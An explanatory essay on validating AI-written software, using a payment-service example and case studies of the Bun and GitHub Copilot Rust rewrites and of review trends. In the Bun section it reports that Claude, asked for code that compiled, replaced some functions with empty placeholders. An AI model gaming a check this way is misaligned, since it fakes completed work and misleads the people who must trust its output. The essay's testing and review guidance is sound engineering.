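A large program usually has a few parts that a team can prove correct and many more that it can only sample. It also depends on outside systems that no test fully imitates. A team can decide whether to accept such a program in five steps:

1. List the harms the program could do.
2. Set a tolerable failure rate for each harm.
3. Prove the small parts where one failure is intolerable and the specification is clear.
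4. Test the rest on random inputs, with an oracle for each harm.
5. Release the program in stages, with a way to go back.

The harms come first because one failure rate for the whole program would count a lost receipt and a lost payment as equally bad.

### A payment service, part by part

Suppose an online marketplace pays an outside firm to process a million card payments a day, and an agent has written a service to replace that firm. The marketplace has records of last year's payments but not the firm's code. Its list of harms might look like this, with invented costs:

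| Harm | Cost of one failure | Tolerable rate | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money vanishes from the ledger, or a customer pays twice | Unlimited, if someone can repeat it | None | Proof |
| Wrong amount charged | £50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.1 million passing tests |
| Valid payment refused | £5 | 1 in 100,000 | 410,000 passing tests |
| Receipt missing or wrong | £0.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 passing tests |

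At a million payments a day, each of the last three rates allows about £50 of damage a day. No rate is tolerable for the first harm because anyone who finds such a fault can trigger it on purpose.

The ledger records who owes what. Its proof must show that each payment adds to one account exactly what it takes from another, and that no request number leads to more than one charge. Both conditions are short and clear, and the proof covers every sequence of requests, including a customer pressing the button twice.

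However, the proof depends on the assumption that the bank treats two messages with the same request number as one payment. This matters when the bank takes the money but the connection drops before the bank's reply arrives, because the service then sends the message again. Most of the bugs that Fonseca's team found in verified systems were at boundaries like this. The marketplace should therefore check the assumption on the bank's test system by cutting the connection at random moments.

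For the other harms, the tester draws payments at random from last year's records. A slow calculator that uses exact fractions checks the amount of each charge. To check for wrongful refusals, the tester replays payments that went through last year, along with the banks' recorded replies, and the service must accept every payment. A short program checks that each receipt matches the ledger.

The zero-failure rule would require 3/p tests for each harm at 95% confidence. But if each of three claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. Limiting each claim's chance of error to a third of 5% keeps the total at or below 5%, but raises the requirement to 4.1/p tests per harm. At 1,000 tests a second, even the largest sample takes just over an hour.

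The table doesn't cover some harms. For example, a leak of card numbers isn't a failure of any single payment, so a count of correct payments doesn't give an upper bound on its probability. The marketplace can avoid most of this risk by having the bank store the card numbers, so that the generated code never handles them.

### From 1% of payments to all of them

In a *staged release*, a new program handles a small share of real use at first and gets more only if nothing goes wrong. This checks what the earlier tests had to imitate, such as the behaviour of real banks and networks. The slow calculator can keep running and check every charge. The marketplace could use these stages for wrong charges:

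| Share of payments | Time | Payments with no wrong charge | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Wrong charges per day at the next stage, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 days | 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The three stages take 12 days. Reaching the last limit with only 1% of payments would take 300 days.

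The first stage mainly limits the damage from a common fault. If the service charges the wrong amount on 1% of payments, the trial will produce about 100 wrong charges on its first day, compared with 10,000 in a full release. The trial handles about 417 payments an hour, so the marketplace has a 98% chance of seeing the fault within the first hour.

A trial is much less useful for detecting wrongful refusals, because banks also refuse payments for good reasons. Suppose they normally refuse 5% of 10,000 payments a day. The marketplace can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least half a percentage point, or about 50 extra refusals a day, but the tolerable rate allows only one extra refusal in ten days. The replayed payments are therefore far better evidence about this harm than the trial.

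The marketplace can switch back only if it keeps its contract with the outside firm and stores its records in a form both systems can read. It should also practise switching back before it has to. Switching back stops further damage but doesn't recover money already in the wrong account, so the marketplace also needs a way to find and refund the affected customers.

### Why a rewrite is easier to validate

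If the marketplace were replacing one of its own programs, the team could use the old version as the reference for differential testing and wouldn't have to write the slow calculator. For a new program, the team has to work out the right answers itself.

An old program also has requirements that nobody wrote down, because users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the software through which customers and the company's own apps reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. To catch these quirks, the engineers checked the new version against the existing Python one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

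The comparison is easier if the old program stays the same during the rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a manual rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because developers keep adding features to the original. When an agent finishes the rewrite in days, the original barely changes in that time.

But the old program may have a bug, and a new program would then do better in the comparison by copying it. A difference can also be an improvement. In the rewrite of Bun, for example, one test required an error message for a file with 25,000 nested levels. The new version failed this test because it used less memory per level and could read the file.

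### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the project's success.

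The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which could test either version because it was written in TypeScript. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million checks in about 60,000 tests. At first, 972 files had failing tests, but two days later only 23 did. Nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

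Developers chose those 1.4 million checks, often to stop particular old bugs from returning, so the checks were not random draws from real use. If they had been, they would have supported a failure rate below about two in a million.

Claude also reviewed the code. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. One found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a piece of memory while another library was still using it. Earlier, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude had replaced some functions with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

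The code was merged before it was publicly released. Users could try the Rust version on a preview channel, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the version number 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the latest public release of Bun was 1.3.14.

Prisma, a company that hosts apps running on Bun, tested the Rust preview on failures it had already encountered. One script repeatedly read the same stored file. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads with the old version, but never went much above 118 MiB in 4,096 reads with the Rust version. Prisma then launched a public beta on the preview because the stable version had faults that customers would certainly run into.

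By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check runs in every build of a Zig program, but its Rust equivalent is left out of the release build. One such check also added a file to a list, so the feature worked on developers' machines but broke after release. A team should therefore run its tests on the exact build it plans to ship.

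Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent had left in place, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more. The fault also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from Zig.

After the merge, Anthropic's security tool reviewed the code 11 times, and the team began fuzzing every parser in Bun. The first 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed changes. Sumner's notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) list 202 fixes, at least seven of them for faults new in the stable release, 1.4.0. That release abandoned some network requests too early and lost the last part of some downloads. The notes don't attribute these faults to the rewrite, and 1.4.0 contained other changes too. But by Sumner's count, 1.4.0 also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version.

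GitHub gradually replaced the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) reports that the new version has 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and combined automated tests with human review. An interface between the old code and the Rust code let them work together, so GitHub could keep releasing the product throughout. GitHub (2026) announced that in late August the command-line version ran on Rust but its terminal interface was still in TypeScript. Jaloza's *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes how Microsoft also moved a product from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

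When a fault appears during a gradual replacement, the team can look for it in the latest piece and put the old piece back. But the team has to write temporary code to connect the old and new versions, which is why Sumner replaced everything at once. GitHub's pieces weren't small. There were 128 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other people can review, and if these contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Headlines credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, as Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), but that sum doesn't include the reviewers' time.

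### Doubled output and the share of changes reverted

Most generated code arrives as a steady flow of changes to existing programs rather than as one large rewrite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Across 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI raised the number by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09, where 2.09 would account for the whole increase.

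A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the new code was as correct as the old, because the share depends on both how many changes are wrong and how often developers notice and revert them. The share would be 2% if 4% of changes were wrong and developers reverted half of those, or if 8% were wrong and they reverted a quarter.

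Faults may well have become harder to notice at this company. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024.

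Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Sumner's team fixed its 19 regressions in the new Rust code, so a count of reverts might have missed all of them. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The data don't show whether these fixes corrected old mistakes or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature, but many faults take longer to appear.

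The total number of failures can also rise while the share of changes that fail stays stable. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, so users may have run into more bad changes even though a smaller share of changes was bad. Also, only changes that a team accepted can be reverted. Microsoft reports that its .NET team merged 535 of 878 pull requests from a coding agent over ten months. Any mistakes in the other 343 matter for judging the agent but would never lead to a revert.

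### How tests, logs and trials mislead

If the payment service fails a test and the agent fixes the service, the tester should keep the failing payment as a permanent test but draw a new random sample for the rest. Rerunning the same 4.1 million payments successfully would show only that the service handles those payments.

Even new samples become less reliable if the agent submits many versions. A version that charges the wrong amount once in a million payments has a 1.7% chance of passing 4.1 million tests. If the agent submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 29%. A marketplace that expects up to 20 versions can run 7.1 million tests on each, which brings the total risk back to 1.7%. The extra tests take less than an hour per version.

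Logs can miss failures because a program often fails without reporting an error. Prisma pauses customers' apps when nobody is using them. After a pause, the old version of Bun still counted its dead database connections as working, and new requests waited forever for a free connection. There were no error messages, so counting errors would not have revealed the problem.

The marketplace should therefore count payments that started but never finished and compare its ledger with the bank's statement every day. It can also plant known faults, such as a missing ledger entry in a test account, and measure how many of them its checks catch.

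Trial traffic can differ from full traffic in more than volume. Suppose a fault occurs only when two payments to the same shop arrive within a millisecond of each other, which happens 100 times a day across the marketplace. If the trial picks 1% of payments at random, the chance that it includes both payments is 1 in 10,000, so the fault would appear about once in 100 days. If the trial takes all the payments of 1% of shops, the fault would appear about once a day. Some faults, such as running out of database connections, may still appear only at full volume.

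Precautions can also make a trial less representative. If the marketplace allows only payments under £200 in the first stage, the trial limits the damage but gives no evidence about larger payments. Similarly, Claude Code made heavy demands on Bun, but it was only one application. One of the faults in version 1.4.0 made Bun drop necessary code when developers combined files with a certain kind of plugin, so an application whose files were never combined this way wouldn't have triggered it.

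### When to test or prove again

A proof or test result applies to a particular program under particular conditions, so the marketplace should decide in advance which changes require new evidence.

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| The ledger's code | Prove it again, then repeat the staged release |
| Any other code | Run new random tests for every harm that the code could cause |
| The compiler, a library or a setting | Recheck the proof and test the new build |
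| The bank's handling of repeated messages | Check the proof's assumption, and write a new proof if it no longer holds |
| Prices or legal requirements | Update the specification and the oracles, then test or prove again |
| The customers or what they buy | Test on a sample that includes the new kinds of payment |
| Traffic rises above the highest level tested | Test at the new level |
| The proof checker turns out to have a bug | Recheck the proof with a corrected version |

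The release of a new AI model doesn't require any of this, because the existing program stays the same. The new model matters only when it writes or changes code.

Changes in customers are the easiest to overlook, because nobody has edited the program. If the marketplace starts selling in Kuwait, for example, it will handle dinars, which have three decimal places instead of two. A service that rounds every amount to two places could have passed 4.1 million tests on pounds and euros and still charge many Kuwaiti customers the wrong amount. The service should refuse any currency until someone has added it to the tests.

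Failures in use can also be a reason to test again. The marketplace tolerates an average of one wrong charge a day. At exactly that rate, the service would make five or more wrong charges on only about one day in 270, so the marketplace could go back to the outside firm whenever it sees five in a day. For double charges, one case should be enough, because the proof rules them out, so either one of its assumptions is false or the checker accepted a bad proof.

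Even when the number of failures is within the limit, someone should check whether the tests could have caught each failure. If last year's records contain no similar payments, the tester needs to add some. If they do, and the slow calculator accepted the wrong amount, the calculator is faulty. The marketplace then has to correct it and repeat the tests, because other wrong charges may have passed the earlier ones.
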